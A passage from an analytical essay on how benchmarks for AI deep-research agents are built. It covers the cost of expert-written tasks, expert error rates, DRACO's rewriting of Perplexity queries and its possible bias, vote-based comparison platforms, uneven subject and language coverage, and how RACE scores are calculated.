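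At 28 hours each, a thousand tasks would take 14 people a year of full-time work. The expert-written sets in the table have between 65 and 214 tasks, while Wang, Chen and colleagues produced 500 without expert authors. Small sets make it harder to draw conclusions, especially about a single subject. Only five of the ResearchRubrics prompts concern current events, so one unusual prompt can noticeably change an agent's score on that subject. In the consulting benchmark, OpenAI's agent met the standard for acceptance on 11 of the 70 tasks, and Anthropic's and Google's each met it on nine. Asthana and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the three on this measure, although a finer-grained score did separate OpenAI's agent from Anthropic's.

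Evaluation, as well as expert labour, keeps these sets small. Du and colleagues limited theirs to 100 tasks because running agents and evaluating their reports takes considerable resources. *DR. BENCH* raises the same objection to automatically built sets with thousands of tasks. However, someone with a very large set can run a sample of it and keep the rest for later.

The amount of labour needed to write tasks matters more when the tasks have to be replaced. Writing a new ResearchRubrics every year would take another 2,800 hours each time, whereas the DeepScholar-Bench program can collect new papers with little extra work. Date placeholders in LiveResearchBench help some tasks last longer because the correct answer changes while the question stays the same.

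Some benchmark builders save expert time by having experts review or annotate instead of writing everything. For *OfficeTown*, 71 experts assessed candidate tasks and made 3,842 recommendations to edit, remove, merge or split criteria. For *LifeSearch*, crowd workers supplied the requests and experts annotated the 4,014 criteria for its 203 tasks. The specialists who checked DeepResearch Bench II spent about three hours per task, roughly a ninth of the time spent on each ResearchRubrics prompt. However, Sharma and colleagues point out that reviewers can stay anchored to the draft.

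### How often experts are wrong

Benchmarks that rely on experts usually treat their judgement as the truth. The DeepFact researchers tested how accurately experts check claims in agents' reports. They recruited PhD students in control theory, environmental engineering, education, public health and engineering management, each with at least one first-author paper in the relevant area. Each student wrote six research questions within their specialism. Three agents produced two reports each, and from each agent's pair the student chose the report they felt most confident about checking. The students then judged around 40 claims per report, which the researchers had selected for importance and risk of error.

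The researchers hid 143 claims with known answers among the 621 in the test set. They created 120 of these by introducing errors into real sentences, for example by reversing cause and effect or dropping a qualification. The other 23 were narrow statements that the cited source clearly supported. The students knew about the hidden tests and knew that full payment depended on passing them. Working alone, they got 87 of the 143 hidden claims right (60.8%).

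The 60.8% mainly reflects how many planted errors the students caught, and doesn't mean that experts are wrong about 40% of ordinary claims. Most of the hidden claims were false, so a student who rejected everything would have scored 84%, and one who accepted everything would have scored 16%. Without the planted errors, only 27% of the claims in the test set are unsupported, and accepting everything would be right 73% of the time. The sample is also small, since 15 reports at three per student implies five students.

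In three further rounds, the students saw the verdicts and reasons of increasingly strong AI agents and decided whether to revise their own verdicts. Their accuracy on the hidden claims rose to 80.4%, then 85.3% and then 90.9%. In the first of these rounds, they corrected their mistakes on 22.4% of the claims after seeing a correct verdict, and a wrong verdict misled them on only 2.8%. They corrected none of the 11.2% on which both they and the agent were wrong. The procedure sends a claim for review only when the agent disagrees with the existing verdict, so shared mistakes tend to survive. The students always had an agent's reasons in front of them when they reviewed a claim, so some of the improvement may have come simply from looking again.

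DeepFact's pilot work suggests that adding a second expert, the usual way to catch an expert's mistakes, helps less than one would expect. Reviewers from a slightly different specialism often deferred to the first expert, which raised agreement without improving accuracy. If the same happens when people write tasks, the second and third people to work on a ResearchRubrics prompt will probably catch unclear wording more often than factual errors.

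Finished benchmarks also contain mistakes. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), specialists found errors in 30 of 50 expert-written questions on condensed matter theory. They repaired 29 and dropped one. The same audit covered 230 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam and attributed 86 of 98 rejections to errors in the benchmark and eight to the model. *HLE-Verified* (2026), a corrected version of the exam, cites a 2025 analysis that judged about 30% of the original's chemistry and biology answers likely to be wrong. These are closed questions with stored answers, but the criteria for grading open-ended tasks can also contain wrong facts.

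How much this matters depends on what the expert contributes. DeepFact didn't test whether specialists know which questions are worth asking or what a good report should cover, so its results give no reason to doubt their judgment on either. But a criterion that states a fact, such as the size of a market, needs a source that others can check and a way to correct it later. Benchmark builders could also test their reviewers by mixing a few deliberately faulty drafts with the real ones and counting how many the reviewers catch.

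### Clear questions and invented needs

The best reason to pay for experts is that they know what an answer should contain even when the question doesn't ask for it. Sharma and colleagues call these unstated needs implicit requirements. For example, a good explanation of a medical treatment also mentions side effects or costs. A user's query doesn't reveal such requirements, and a source article shows only what its author chose to include. Missed implicit requirements, together with failures to combine information from different sources, made up 45–50% of the agents' failures on Sharma and colleagues' benchmark. Most of the missed implicit requirements were optional criteria, which suggests that the agents usually covered the essentials but left out what distinguishes a very good answer.

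Experts can also make tasks difficult in the ways that real work is difficult, as the consulting traps do, and define the scope clearly enough for every agent to answer the same question. But tasks this clear rarely test whether an agent can work out what a user intends. People surveyed for LiveResearchBench said they valued answers that picked up the intention behind a request as well as its wording, yet the finished tasks state that intention outright. Even the ResearchRubrics prompts labelled as the most open-ended average 130 words, compared with 76 for the most fully specified, while the cold-chain request in DRACO has 14.

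*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) describes a way to restore some of the vagueness using a model. The researchers collected real users' first requests, each paired with a clarified version. They had a model make the clarified versions vague again, then asked GPT-4o to tell the results from the users' first requests. GPT-4o was right 58% of the time in one run and 54% in another, compared with 50% for guessing. They then applied the method to DeepResearch Bench and other benchmarks. A builder could therefore test agents on both a clear and a vague version of each task, though both would still be based on a need that a specialist had invented.

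This is a more serious objection, because people who write questions to test an agent don't need the answers to make a decision. They may choose questions that interest specialists or that they expect agents to get wrong. Xu and colleagues mostly avoid this problem by using questions that arose in research. But they favored questions whose answers could be verified, and some of the answers researchers most want are hard to verify.

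The need to grade answers also affects what experts may ask. The DeepFact researchers told their question writers to avoid predictions and matters of opinion. This suits a test of factual accuracy but excludes much of what people want from research, such as whether a product is worth buying. *DR. BENCH* includes "fuel cars" among the terms that count as off-topic for a question about electric vehicles, so a report could lose marks for a useful comparison. Sharma and colleagues criticise ResearcherBench for covering only AI, and another benchmark, Mind2Web 2, for restricting its prompts so that a model can grade the answers.

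The *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) describes a benchmark that uses expert-written tasks for only two of its nine subjects. Experts wrote 20 tasks each for law and finance, along with the rubrics. For each of the other seven subjects, the agent's developers selected ten queries from real users. This reserves experts for fields where an outsider might not know what to ask, although the healthcare tasks also came from users.

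## Drawing tasks from real users' queries

Unlike an invented task, a real user's query is a question that somebody wanted answered. But it is awkward to use as a test question because it may contain the user's name or employer, may leave out things that only the user knows, and comes without an answer to grade against. Benchmark builders usually fix these problems before they use a query, and most of the fixes make the task less like what the user typed.

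### From a Perplexity query to a DRACO task

Zhong and colleagues built DRACO in five stages from tens of millions of requests to Perplexity's deep research agent. They began with a random sample of 1,000 difficult English queries from September and October 2025. They identified difficult queries by whether the user had given a thumbs-down or reacted negatively in some other way.

A language model then cleaned each query, so that no human analyst saw the original. Its instructions list nearly 30 kinds of personal detail to replace with placeholders, from names to vehicle identification numbers. The model also had to resolve ambiguities, for example by turning "recently" into a definite period, which can add a good deal to a query. In one example from the instructions, a user who has seen a tweet about alternatives to a training method for language models asks about the state of the field.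 The cleaned version is a request to compare the effectiveness, cost and adoption of three named alternatives.

The third stage added context and scope through six prompts, each applied to the previous one's output. The first gave the request a professional persona, such as an analyst or engineer. The other five added an answer format, one or two authoritative sources, a date range, two to four comparable companies or products, and two to four regions. Zhong and colleagues chose these additions because users of Perplexity's agent tend to get better results when they supply such details.

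In the fourth stage, a model filtered the rewritten queries, keeping only those that had a clear end point, that experts would largely agree on how to answer well, and that were difficult because of the need to find or combine information rather than sheer volume. "Which TV should I buy?" fails because it is subjective. The alternative suggested in the instructions is to compare three named televisions on brightness, colour accuracy and motion handling. The instructions also rule out any request that refers to an attached file.

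Finally, the researchers sampled 100 of the remaining tasks to match the mix of subjects among Perplexity's users, and in-house experts reviewed them for quality and security.

### How much of the request survives

The cold-chain request had 14 words after cleaning and 65 after the third stage:

| | After cleaning | After rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Who is asking | Not stated | A procurement lead for a pharmaceutical cold chain |
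| Where | Not stated | West Africa |
| Which products | Not stated | Thermo King, Carrier Transicold and off-grid alternatives |
| Reliability | Without electricity | Without electricity on journeys of 12 hours or more |
| Monitoring | Temperature | Temperature in real time, by cellular or satellite link |
| Maintenance | Mentioned | Available in Accra, Lagos, Dakar and Abidjan |
| Cost | Per dose | Per vaccine dose delivered, to World Health Organization standards |

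The rewritten task keeps all four points of comparison but puts them in a new situation. By Zhong and colleagues' account, the rewriting model was given only the cleaned query, so it must have added West Africa, the four cities and the two manufacturers itself. The user may have been planning deliveries in rural India or writing a student essay. A report could therefore fail the task even if it would have satisfied that user, or get full marks and be useless to them.

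Some other queries changed less, and some changed more. A question about independent directors under Nasdaq's rules gained little beyond full sentences. The cleaned version of a question about tax-efficient investing on an irregular freelance income mentions only "my situation". The model replaced this with invented details about a 42-year-old graphic designer in Toronto who earns 95,000 Canadian dollars and has children aged 8 and 11.

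The rewriting also makes DRACO a less reliable guide to what Perplexity's users ask about. Its tasks require sources from 40 countries, but one of the six prompts told the model to add regions, so some of those countries may not have been in the users' original queries.

Some of these queries may have been difficult because they were vague. If the agent disappointed the cold-chain user because it guessed the wrong region, stating the region removes the difficulty for which the researchers selected the query. The task may still be hard, but because of what the model added. Zhong and colleagues accept that their additions risk over-specifying the tasks and reducing the natural variety of users' queries.

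### Which way the selection leans

Perplexity's agent came first on DRACO. It scored 70.5% running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 67.2% on the older Opus 4.5, while Google's agent scored 59.0% and the better of OpenAI's two agents 52.1%. Perplexity also led in all ten subject areas, by 1.6 to 21.6 points, and under each of the three judge models tested. Perplexity built the benchmark from its own traffic, so suspicion of this result is reasonable, but two of the most unusual steps in the process probably lowered its score.

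DRACO uses users' dissatisfaction to find difficult queries. Some queries are hard for every agent, but the sample also includes ones that exposed weaknesses particular to Perplexity's product, which puts Perplexity's agent at a disadvantage. BrowseComp's selection did the same to OpenAI's models. The effect on DRACO is probably weaker, because an agent that failed by bad luck can succeed on a second attempt, and because Perplexity's product had changed by the time of the test. The sample ends in October 2025, before Anthropic released either of the Claude models that Perplexity's agent used in the test.

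In the other step, after two experts had agreed on a rubric, the researchers used it to grade a report from Perplexity's agent. If the report scored above 90%, they sent the task back for revision because either the task was too simple or the rubric too lenient. This happened to about 45% of the tasks. No other agent's scores triggered revisions, so a task on which only another agent did well stayed as it was. This puts Perplexity's agent at a disadvantage against an equally good agent with different strengths.

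On nearly half the tasks, Perplexity's agent had already met almost all the requirements that two experts had set, and the experts then made the rubric or the task harder. The agent's 70.5% therefore partly reflects these revisions, and the remaining 29.5% can't be read as the share of users' needs that it leaves unmet.

Other features of the process probably help Perplexity. Its engineers can study millions of similar requests when they improve the agent, while Google's and OpenAI's engineers only have their own users' requests. People also tend to return to a product for the things it does well, so over time more of Perplexity's requests are for those things. The third stage then adds the kind of detail associated with success on Perplexity. If the language model that helped experts draft the rubrics resembled the one inside Perplexity's agent, the rubrics may also favour points that such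 models usually make.

How these effects balance is an open question. Zhong and colleagues could measure one of them by grading every agent on the original rubrics. If Perplexity's lead is larger on those, the revisions lowered its score.

Claude Opus 4.6 with only search and code tools scored 59.8%, and Zhong and colleagues treat Perplexity's advantage over it as evidence that the way an agent organises its work matters, as well as the underlying model. But their prompt also weakens this comparison, because it told Claude to finish with an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence percentage, a format that suits a closed question rather than a report. The gap between the two was widest on presentation (90.3% against 73.8%), where the wrong format would lower the score most.

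Drawing tasks from Perplexity's users doesn't guarantee that Perplexity's agent will score highest. In *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (2026), Microsoft reported that its agent beat Perplexity's best result by 7.0 points, or 13.88%. Those figures imply a baseline of 50.4%, which is what Perplexity's agent scored with GPT-5.2 as the judge. Like Perplexity, Microsoft was testing its own product, but it had no part in choosing the tasks.

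### Search logs, trending topics and crowd workers

Ning and colleagues avoid most of the rewriting. They took their Bing queries from Researchy Questions, a set of about 96,000, ranked those in its test portion by how many documents users had clicked, and kept the top 1,000. This method selects queries by users' interest instead of their disappointment, and no agent's failures affect the choice. Click counts are still an indirect signal, since people may open many pages because a question has many sides or because the first few pages were poor.

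These queries come from real users, but those users expected a list of links rather than a report. They had no reason to explain their circumstances or specify a format, as they might for an agent that spends several minutes on a report.

The clicked pages also serve as the answer key. Perplexity's agent did best, covering 72.5% of their key points and contradicting about 1%. But a click only shows that a title looked promising, so the page may not answer the question. An agent that finds a better page than the users did also gets no credit for the points that page adds.

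Two newer benchmarks emphasise users' real needs, but neither uses queries that people sent to a working system. Han, Liu and colleagues (2026) built *DailyReport* from trending topics on Facebook, Reddit, Weibo, Zhihu and similar platforms. They collected posts about each topic and the comments below them. Recruited experts read these and wrote 150 tasks, of which 100 mainly require finding facts and 50 require more analysis. One task is to list the Chinese universities in the top 100 of the 2026 QS rankings and analyse their strengths and weaknesses. The paper calls this an "authentic user query", but an expert wrote it after seeing what people were discussing during the admissions season.

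These are expert-written tasks with better evidence of demand than most. The comments show which subjects people care about that month, but not how those people would phrase a question to an agent. The method can supply new tasks as topics change, but only popular topics qualify, so it misses needs that people rarely discuss in public, such as information about a rare illness or a supplier for an unusual part.

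DailyReport's "user preference" score is also only loosely connected to users, since no users rated the responses. Instead, the experts who wrote each task estimated how a user would rate a response that failed on one part of it. A formula combines these estimates with a judge model's marks into a score from 1 to 4. The best system, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with search tools, scored 2.89.

The tasks in *LifeSearch* began as queries from crowd workers it hired, although it calls them "real-user query seeds" and its comparison table gives it the same tick for real users' queries as DRACO. Some of the seeds were requests to handle files or write software. A model discarded those that didn't involve searching for information, and edited the rest to remove instructions such as creating a local file. AI researchers then chose the tasks that were complex and clear enough.

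Experts changed the surviving requests further. They usually split each one into two to four subtasks and added requirements to test particular abilities, such as resolving conflicts between sources. They then rewrote the result in the voice of a user with a concrete problem. The whole process took more than 4,500 hours for 203 tasks, or about 22 hours per task, close to the 28 hours per prompt for ResearchRubrics. Starting from existing requests saved little labour because most of the work was refining the tasks and writing the criteria.

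Crowd workers are paid to ask questions, though they may well care about the topics. Of these four benchmarks, only DRACO and DeepResearchGym use live queries.

### Letting the person who asked choose the better answer

Another approach is to have people ask their own questions and judge the answers. *Deep Research Comparator*, a platform built at Carnegie Mellon University and Amazon, sends each question to two anonymous agents and shows their reports side by side. The person who asked votes for the better report, so nobody has to write a reference report or a rubric.

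In a trial described in *Deep Research Comparator* (2025), 17 university students and industry researchers compared three agents on 176 queries. The researchers turned the votes into ratings and compared them with automatic scores for clarity and insight, which a model judge had given the agents on DeepResearchGym's questions:

| Agent | Rating from votes | Clarity | Insight |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Researcher | 1,135 | 89.8 | 90.4 |
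| Perplexity Deep Research | 1,087 | 89.5 | 89.3 |
| The platform's baseline agent | 1,000 | 89.4 | 79.4 |

The three agents rank in the same order in every column, and the paper concludes that human and automatic rankings align closely. However, two unrelated rankings of three agents would match one time in six, and the clarity scores are practically equal. On the usual scale for such ratings, the 48-point gap between the top two means that GPT Researcher should win about 57% of their contests. If the votes were spread evenly, each pair of agents was compared only about 60 times, so chance could easily have produced that lead. The result is consistent with agreement between people and the judge, but establishing that agreement would take more agents and more votes.

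Participants could also approve or reject individual steps in an agent's work. They preferred GPT Researcher's reports but approved only 75% of its steps, compared with about 90% of each other agent's. The paper suggests that GPT Researcher's progress messages were too abstract to follow. Ratings of the visible steps may therefore depend as much on what developers choose to show as on how well the agent did its research.

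The platform also gave participants four fixed questions to measure how far they agreed with one another. On each question, at least 75% of the votes favoured GPT Researcher over Perplexity's agent. GPT Researcher ranked first overall and the baseline last, but votes between those two split evenly on three questions and 60 to 40 on the fourth. The percentages suggest that only a handful of people voted on each pair, which may partly explain the close votes. The choice of questions may also have contributed. One asks how product lifecycle management affects sustainability in the remote car starter industry, which few participants probably needed to know.

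*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) is far larger. It collected 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes from 11,650 users in 136 countries over seven weeks in spring 2025. The systems were mostly chat models with web search, and their answers averaged between about 170 and 420 words depending on the type of request, so the results may not carry over to long reports.

Miroyan and colleagues argue that the person who wrote a prompt is the right judge because only that person knows the intention behind it. Three experts judged 100 of the comparisons and, excluding ties, agreed with the user 68% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random choices. The disagreement may partly reflect knowledge only the user had and partly users' mistakes, which can't be separated using the votes alone.

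Their analysis of citations suggests that users do mistakenly favor answers with irrelevant citations. They used a language model to compare each cited page in about 800 conversations with the claim it was meant to support, then tested which features of an answer were associated with winning votes. Citations that supported the claim had a coefficient of 0.29, and irrelevant citations had one of 0.27. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect. This is a correlation, but it fits the explanation that many users see a citation and don't open it.

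The finding is also relevant to DRACO, which selected queries based on users' displeasure. A user who receives a convincing but false answer has no reason to complain, so the sample probably underrepresents the more dangerous failures, which users don't notice.

### What the realism costs

These six sources of tasks differ in whose question they use, who writes the final wording and what they use in place of a reference answer:

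| Source | Whose question | Final wording | In place of a reference answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRACO, Zhong and colleagues | Perplexity users | A model | Rubrics by experts with a model's help |
| DeepResearchGym, Ning and colleagues | Bing users | The users | Key points from clicked pages |
| DailyReport, Han, Liu and colleagues | Experts, after reading posts and comments | The experts | Criteria by a model and experts |
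| *LifeSearch* | Hired crowd workers | Experts | Rubrics by experts |
| *Deep Research Comparator* | Participants in a trial | The participants | Their votes |
| Search Arena, Miroyan and colleagues | Visitors to a public website | The visitors | Their votes |

Privacy is the hardest problem to avoid. Perplexity kept the original queries from its analysts, so nobody can compare a DRACO task with what the user typed. Even the published "before" versions are a model's output. This protects users, but outsiders have to take the tasks' realism largely on trust. Miroyan and colleagues instead obtained users' consent at the start and published the conversations. That makes the questions easier to check, but people who know that strangers may read their questions will probably avoid mentioning their health, debts or employer. Perplexity could combine the two methods by asking a few hundred users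 for permission to compare their original queries with the finished tasks.

Vagueness in users' queries is partly a defect and partly something a benchmark should test. In real use, an agent can ask what the user means. More than a fifth of Search Arena's conversations had more than one turn, usually because the user clarified the request or followed up on it. Most benchmarks allow only one turn. On *LifeSearch*, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes asked a question before starting its research. No user was there to reply, so the run could end without a report, even though a real user might have welcomed the question.

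Rewriting a query until it needs no clarification avoids this problem but leaves that ability untested. A benchmark builder who has both the original and the rewritten query, as Perplexity does, could run agents on each. The rewritten query would allow a fair comparison, and the original would show what agents do when they have to guess. The original would need its own rubric, limited to points that any sensible reading of the request requires. For the cold chain query, the rubric could include a cost per dose but not service centres in Dakar.

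The lack of a reference answer also affects, less visibly, which queries are kept. DRACO's filter removes questions on which experts would disagree, and its reviewers could drop a task while working on the rubric and replace it with another on the same subject. Both steps favour requests that are easy to grade. Voting avoids this bias, since a person can prefer one answer about which television to buy over another without a list of criteria. But votes apply only to the answers people saw, so testing a new agent requires recruiting voters again, whereas DRACO's rubrics can grade any number of new reports.

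DRACO covers only English queries from people who chose Perplexity, and only Perplexity has the data to renew it. A better benchmark would pool queries from several companies, draw equally on each agent's failures, and use an agent that isn't being ranked to find rubrics that are too lenient. However, companies have little incentive to share their logs.

A company that only wants to improve its own agent has fewer of these problems. It only needs to represent its own users, and it doesn't need to publish their queries. With their consent, it can keep the original wording of the queries and ask those users whether the report helped.

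## Checking which subjects and kinds of question are covered

A benchmark with two medical tasks can't show how well agents handle medical questions, however good those tasks are. Readers can find gaps like this by counting the tasks for each subject, language and region, and by classifying what the questions require.

### Setting the proportions from a query log

Du and colleagues based the subject mix of DeepResearch Bench on 96,147 queries that people had typed into a chatbot with web search. They used a language model, DeepSeek-V3, to pick out the queries that needed several rounds of searching, some analysis and a report. This left 44,019, or 46%. The same model sorted these into 22 topics, with the largest shares in science and technology and in business and finance. Du and colleagues then divided the benchmark's 100 tasks, half in Chinese and half in English, among the topics in proportion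 to these shares.

The topics therefore follow real use, although the experts who wrote the tasks decided what to ask about each topic. The proportions also depend on who used that chatbot and on the list of topics. The list includes religion, games and fashion but not politics, so a question about an election has to go under another heading.

A hundred tasks spread over 22 topics and two languages average 2.3 per combination, with more for popular topics and fewer for the rest. Du and colleagues found that every model scored below its own average on the Chinese transportation tasks, and concluded that these tasks were harder. That is reasonable, but the low scores aren't evidence that agents are weak on transportation, and testing more agents on the same tasks wouldn't change that, because another two or three tasks on the subject might have been easy.

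*Deep Researcher with Sequential Plan Reflection and Candidates Crossover* (Prateek, 2026) reports one agent's scores on all 22 topics, which range from 42.4 for travel to 50.8 for software. Each topic has four or five tasks. If the agent's scores on individual tasks had a standard deviation of 5 points for reasons unrelated to the topic, chance alone would typically put about 9 points between the highest and lowest topic averages. On the same assumption, measuring one topic to within 2 points either way would take about 24 tasks, and measuring all 22 would take more than 500.

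### Counting subjects

Other benchmarks have similar numbers of tasks but divide them very differently:

| Benchmark | Source of the tasks | Tasks | Subject categories | Tasks per category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReportBench, Li, Zeng and colleagues | arXiv surveys | 100 | 10, mostly science and engineering | 10 on average |
| DeepResearch Bench II, Li, Du and colleagues | Experts' articles | 132 | 22 | 6 on average |
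| *DRBench Pro* | Wikipedia | 144 | 24 | 6 each |
| ResearcherBench, Xu and colleagues | Researchers' questions | 65 | AI research only | 65 |
| ResearchRubrics, Sharma and colleagues | Experts | 101 | 9 and "other", including consumer questions | 5 to 17 |
| DeepResearch Bench, Du and colleagues | Experts | 100 | 22 | 4.5 on average |
| *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* | Experts and users | 110 | 9 | 10 or 20 |
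| *MiroEval* | Users' patterns and web trends | 100 | 12 | 8 on average |
| DRACO, Zhong and colleagues | Perplexity users | 100 | 10 | 10 on average |

These numbers can overstate a benchmark's coverage. For ReportBench, Li, Zeng and colleagues had a model sort arXiv surveys into ten fields, and four experts checked the labels on the final 100. But balancing the fields can't add subjects that arXiv lacks. One field is "Culture, Media, and Digital Content", yet few historians or literary critics post their work on arXiv.

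*DRBench Pro* takes its topics from the same list as DeepResearch Bench, a scheme for sorting web pages called WebOrganizer. It gives each topic six tasks regardless of demand, but starts from only two Wikipedia articles per topic and builds three tasks around each. The six tasks on health may therefore cover only two subjects.

Two of DRACO's ten categories, "Needle in a Haystack" and "Personalized Assistant", describe kinds of task rather than subjects. A hard-to-find fact about a medicine could go under the first instead of under medicine. ResearchRubrics also mixes subjects and kinds of task, with categories for creative writing and current events. Its health questions are filed under general consumer research, along with flat-hunting and travel itineraries. It has 17 prompts on AI and machine learning but only eight on the rest of science, technology, engineering and mathematics.

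A hospital choosing an agent therefore can't rely on the published categories and would have to relabel the tasks. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) did this on a small scale in *CompareDR*, assigning a main subject from a single list to each of 40 tasks from DeepResearch Bench, its successor and ResearchRubrics.

Builders also have to choose between matching the number of tasks on each subject to its share of real queries and writing the same number on every subject. Step-DeepResearch takes its categories from queries seen in business use, but gives law and finance twice as many tasks as any other subject. An agent's overall score therefore depends more on law and finance than it would if all nine subjects counted equally. A builder can avoid this by writing enough tasks on every subject to give a usable result for each, then weighting the subjects by their share of real queries when calculating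 the overall score.

### Counting languages and regions

DRACO's questions are all in English, but Zhong and colleagues list 40 countries from which the tasks require sources. Africa and Asia have 12 each, Europe and the Americas seven each, and Oceania two. The list doesn't include the number of tasks per country, which could be as low as one. The cold-chain task covers maintenance in Accra, Lagos, Dakar and Abidjan, so it alone could account for four of the 12 African countries.

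Language counts can also hide uneven coverage. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (2026) examines 51 benchmarks for language models, which together include 219 languages, and calls their coverage "wide but thin". The ten languages with the most resources appear in a median of 14 of the 15 task categories, while the 160 with the fewest typically appear in one to three categories and only one benchmark.

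An audit should record the language of the questions separately from the language of the sources, because either can affect an agent's performance. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (Costa-jussà, 2026) varied the language of the questions by machine-translating a set of tasks for general-purpose agents into ten languages. All seven agents tested did worse than in English, by 8.8 to 18.4 percentage points, when a task counted as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded. Larger models didn't close the gap. Human experts checked only some of the translations. They found that lost grammatical cues and greater ambiguity were the main causes of failure in languages with non-Latin scripts, so the gap may partly reflect unclear tasks.

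Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Monolingual Deep Research*, changed the language of the sources instead. They kept the English questions and answers from BrowseComp-Plus, a version of BrowseComp with a frozen corpus, and in one test spread the documents evenly over 12 languages. Even strong search tools then found less of the evidence. The four agents tested also cited evidence less reliably and were worse at judging how likely their answers were to be right. Lu and colleagues conclude that agents have trouble using evidence in another language as well as finding it.

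This is closer to what DRACO's English questions require when the best source is in Japanese or Portuguese. An agent may also not search in another language at all. *CocoonBench* (2026) has tasks that can't be solved without evidence in particular languages. Although the ten systems it tested could work in several languages, they often failed to search in all the languages a task required, or searched in them without assembling the results into a checkable chain of evidence.

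DeepResearch Bench and its successor are each split evenly between Chinese and English. According to the *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report*, they also cover the same 22 topics. The even language split makes them useful to a reader who needs an agent to work in Chinese, but they provide little evidence about performance in Arabic or Swahili.

Having the same number of tasks in two languages doesn't make the scores comparable. Wu and colleagues use 20 Chinese and 20 English tasks, with equal numbers of each in every subject. But 15 of the Chinese tasks come from DeepResearch Bench II, while 12 of the English ones come from ResearchRubrics, which supplied no Chinese tasks. They warn that any difference in scores between the languages also reflects this difference in sources. An agent could appear weaker in Chinese because tasks derived from articles are harder for it than tasks written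 by experts. Prateek found that one agent did better on the Chinese half of DeepResearch Bench than on the English half, but the two halves contain different tasks. A fair comparison would need the same tasks in both languages, with people checking the translations.

### Classifying what the questions demand

Two questions about energy can require very different work. One might need a single figure, and the other a comparison of policies in several countries. Sharma and colleagues label each ResearchRubrics task on three measures of difficulty. They call these conceptual breadth, logical nesting and exploration, and each has three levels:

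| Measure | Lowest level | Highest level | Example of the highest level | Tasks at low, middle and high levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth | One topic | More than five sources, or unrelated fields | Analyse the environmental, economic and political influences on renewable energy in Asia | 36, 52, 13 |
| Nesting | One step | Four or more steps that depend on one another | Develop an investment strategy, test it against two past situations and suggest contingency plans | 19, 46, 36 |
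| Openness | Everything specified | Three or more important points left open | Advise somebody who wants to move into a growing career | 29, 55, 17 |

The three agents tested scored lower at each deeper level of nesting. Scores also fell with breadth, but less steeply. A likely reason is that mistakes carry over from one step to the next. An agent with a 90% chance of getting each step right has only a 66% chance of getting four in a row right. In the investment example, misreading current interest rates could spoil the strategy, the test and the contingency plans, and lose points for all three.

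Sharma and colleagues describe a "universal performance collapse" on tasks with more than four steps, but their other figures suggest a smaller decline. Google's agent scored 67.7% overall and about 70% at most difficulty levels. If it averaged 70% on the 65 tasks with shallow or intermediate nesting, it must have averaged about 64% on the 36 deep ones.

The effect of nesting is also hard to separate from the effects of the other two measures, because the three levels of each make 27 combinations, with fewer than four tasks per combination on average. For each measure, prompts at the highest level are the longest on average, which suggests that some tasks are at the highest level of more than one measure. The decline with nesting is plausible, but a firmer test would use pairs of tasks on the same subject that differ only in the number of steps.

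The labels are still useful for checking how preparation changes a task. The original cold-chain request would be labelled highly open and the rewritten version would not, but DRACO's subject count would be the same for both.

*MiroEval* also sorts its 100 queries into ten types by the kind of answer they require. The most common are decisions and recommendations (17), comparisons (16), and listing or checking facts (15). Trend forecasts, calculations, code and document editing together account for 18. The paper presents the spread over both subjects and types as a way to test knowledge and reasoning together. But 12 subjects and ten types make 120 combinations, so at least 20 have no query.

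### Which gaps come with the origin

Tasks derived from documents can cover only what somebody has already written about. They largely leave out personal decisions, such as how a particular freelancer with an irregular income should invest, because no survey article covers them. A narrow range of subjects, however, results from the builders' choice of documents. ReportBench leans towards science because it uses arXiv, while *DRBench Pro* drew 24 topics from Wikipedia. Documents can also provide enough tasks to report results by field. According to *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning*, ResearchQA covers 75 academic fields with an average of 285 questions each, and that average is higher than the total number of questions in ResearchRubrics.

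The subjects of expert-written tasks depend on whom the builders hire. ResearcherBench covers only AI because its builders chose to collect AI questions, and they could have approached historians instead. Collecting many tasks per subject is harder, since each one takes many hours of skilled work, but builders can decide how to use those hours. For example, Du and colleagues could have had their model label the 44,019 queries by breadth, nesting and openness as well as topic, then asked the experts for tasks in the same proportions.

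Live queries leave out people who don't use the service and subjects its users don't ask about, and no method of sampling the log can fix that. But DRACO's builders chose to restrict it to English, and they chose how many tasks to include per subject. They had tens of millions of requests to draw on, so even a subject that accounts for one request in 10,000 would have provided thousands of candidates.

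## Deciding what a good answer is: reference reports and rubrics

Benchmark builders can define a good answer to an open-ended task with a reference report, a rubric or both. DeepResearch Bench uses both in a method Du and colleagues call RACE (Reference-based Adaptive Criteria-driven Evaluation). Other teams have applied RACE to their own tasks and references, and its scores are easy to misread.

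### How RACE calculates a score

The judge first reads the task without any reports and divides the total weight among comprehensiveness, insight, instruction following and readability. It does this several times, and RACE averages the results. Du and colleagues give the judge an example about investing in suburban charging stations for electric vehicles, in which insight gets a weight of 0.35, comprehensiveness 0.30, instruction following 0.20 and readability 0.15.

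Next, the judge writes weighted criteria for each quality. For a task on how remote work affects commercial property in large American cities, one criterion is whether the report covers offices, shops and industrial buildings, including their vacancies, rents and values. This criterion carries 20% of the weight for comprehensiveness. A task has about 25 criteria on average, according to Sharma and colleagues.

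A model then removes the citations from the agent's report, since long or complicated ones can affect the marks. Finally, the judge reads the report alongside a reference report on the same task and marks both from 0 to 10 on each criterion, where 4 to 6 means average and 8 to 10 excellent. RACE uses the weights to combine these into one mark for each report and calculates:

score = 100 × agent's mark / (agent's mark + reference's mark)

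| Agent's mark out of 10 | Score if the reference gets 8 | Score if the reference gets 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33.3 | 40.0 |
| 6 | 42.9 | 50.0 |
| 8 | 50.0 | 57.1 |
| 9 | 52.9 | 60.0 |
| 10 | 55.6 | 62.5 |

A report as good as the reference scores 50, but the highest possible score depends on the reference. If the reference gets 8 out of 10, a perfect report scores 55.6. RACE calculates a score for each task before averaging, so an extra mark counts for more on tasks with weak references. Going from 8 to 9 against a reference of 8 adds 2.9 points, while going from 5 to 6 against a reference of 5 adds 4.5.

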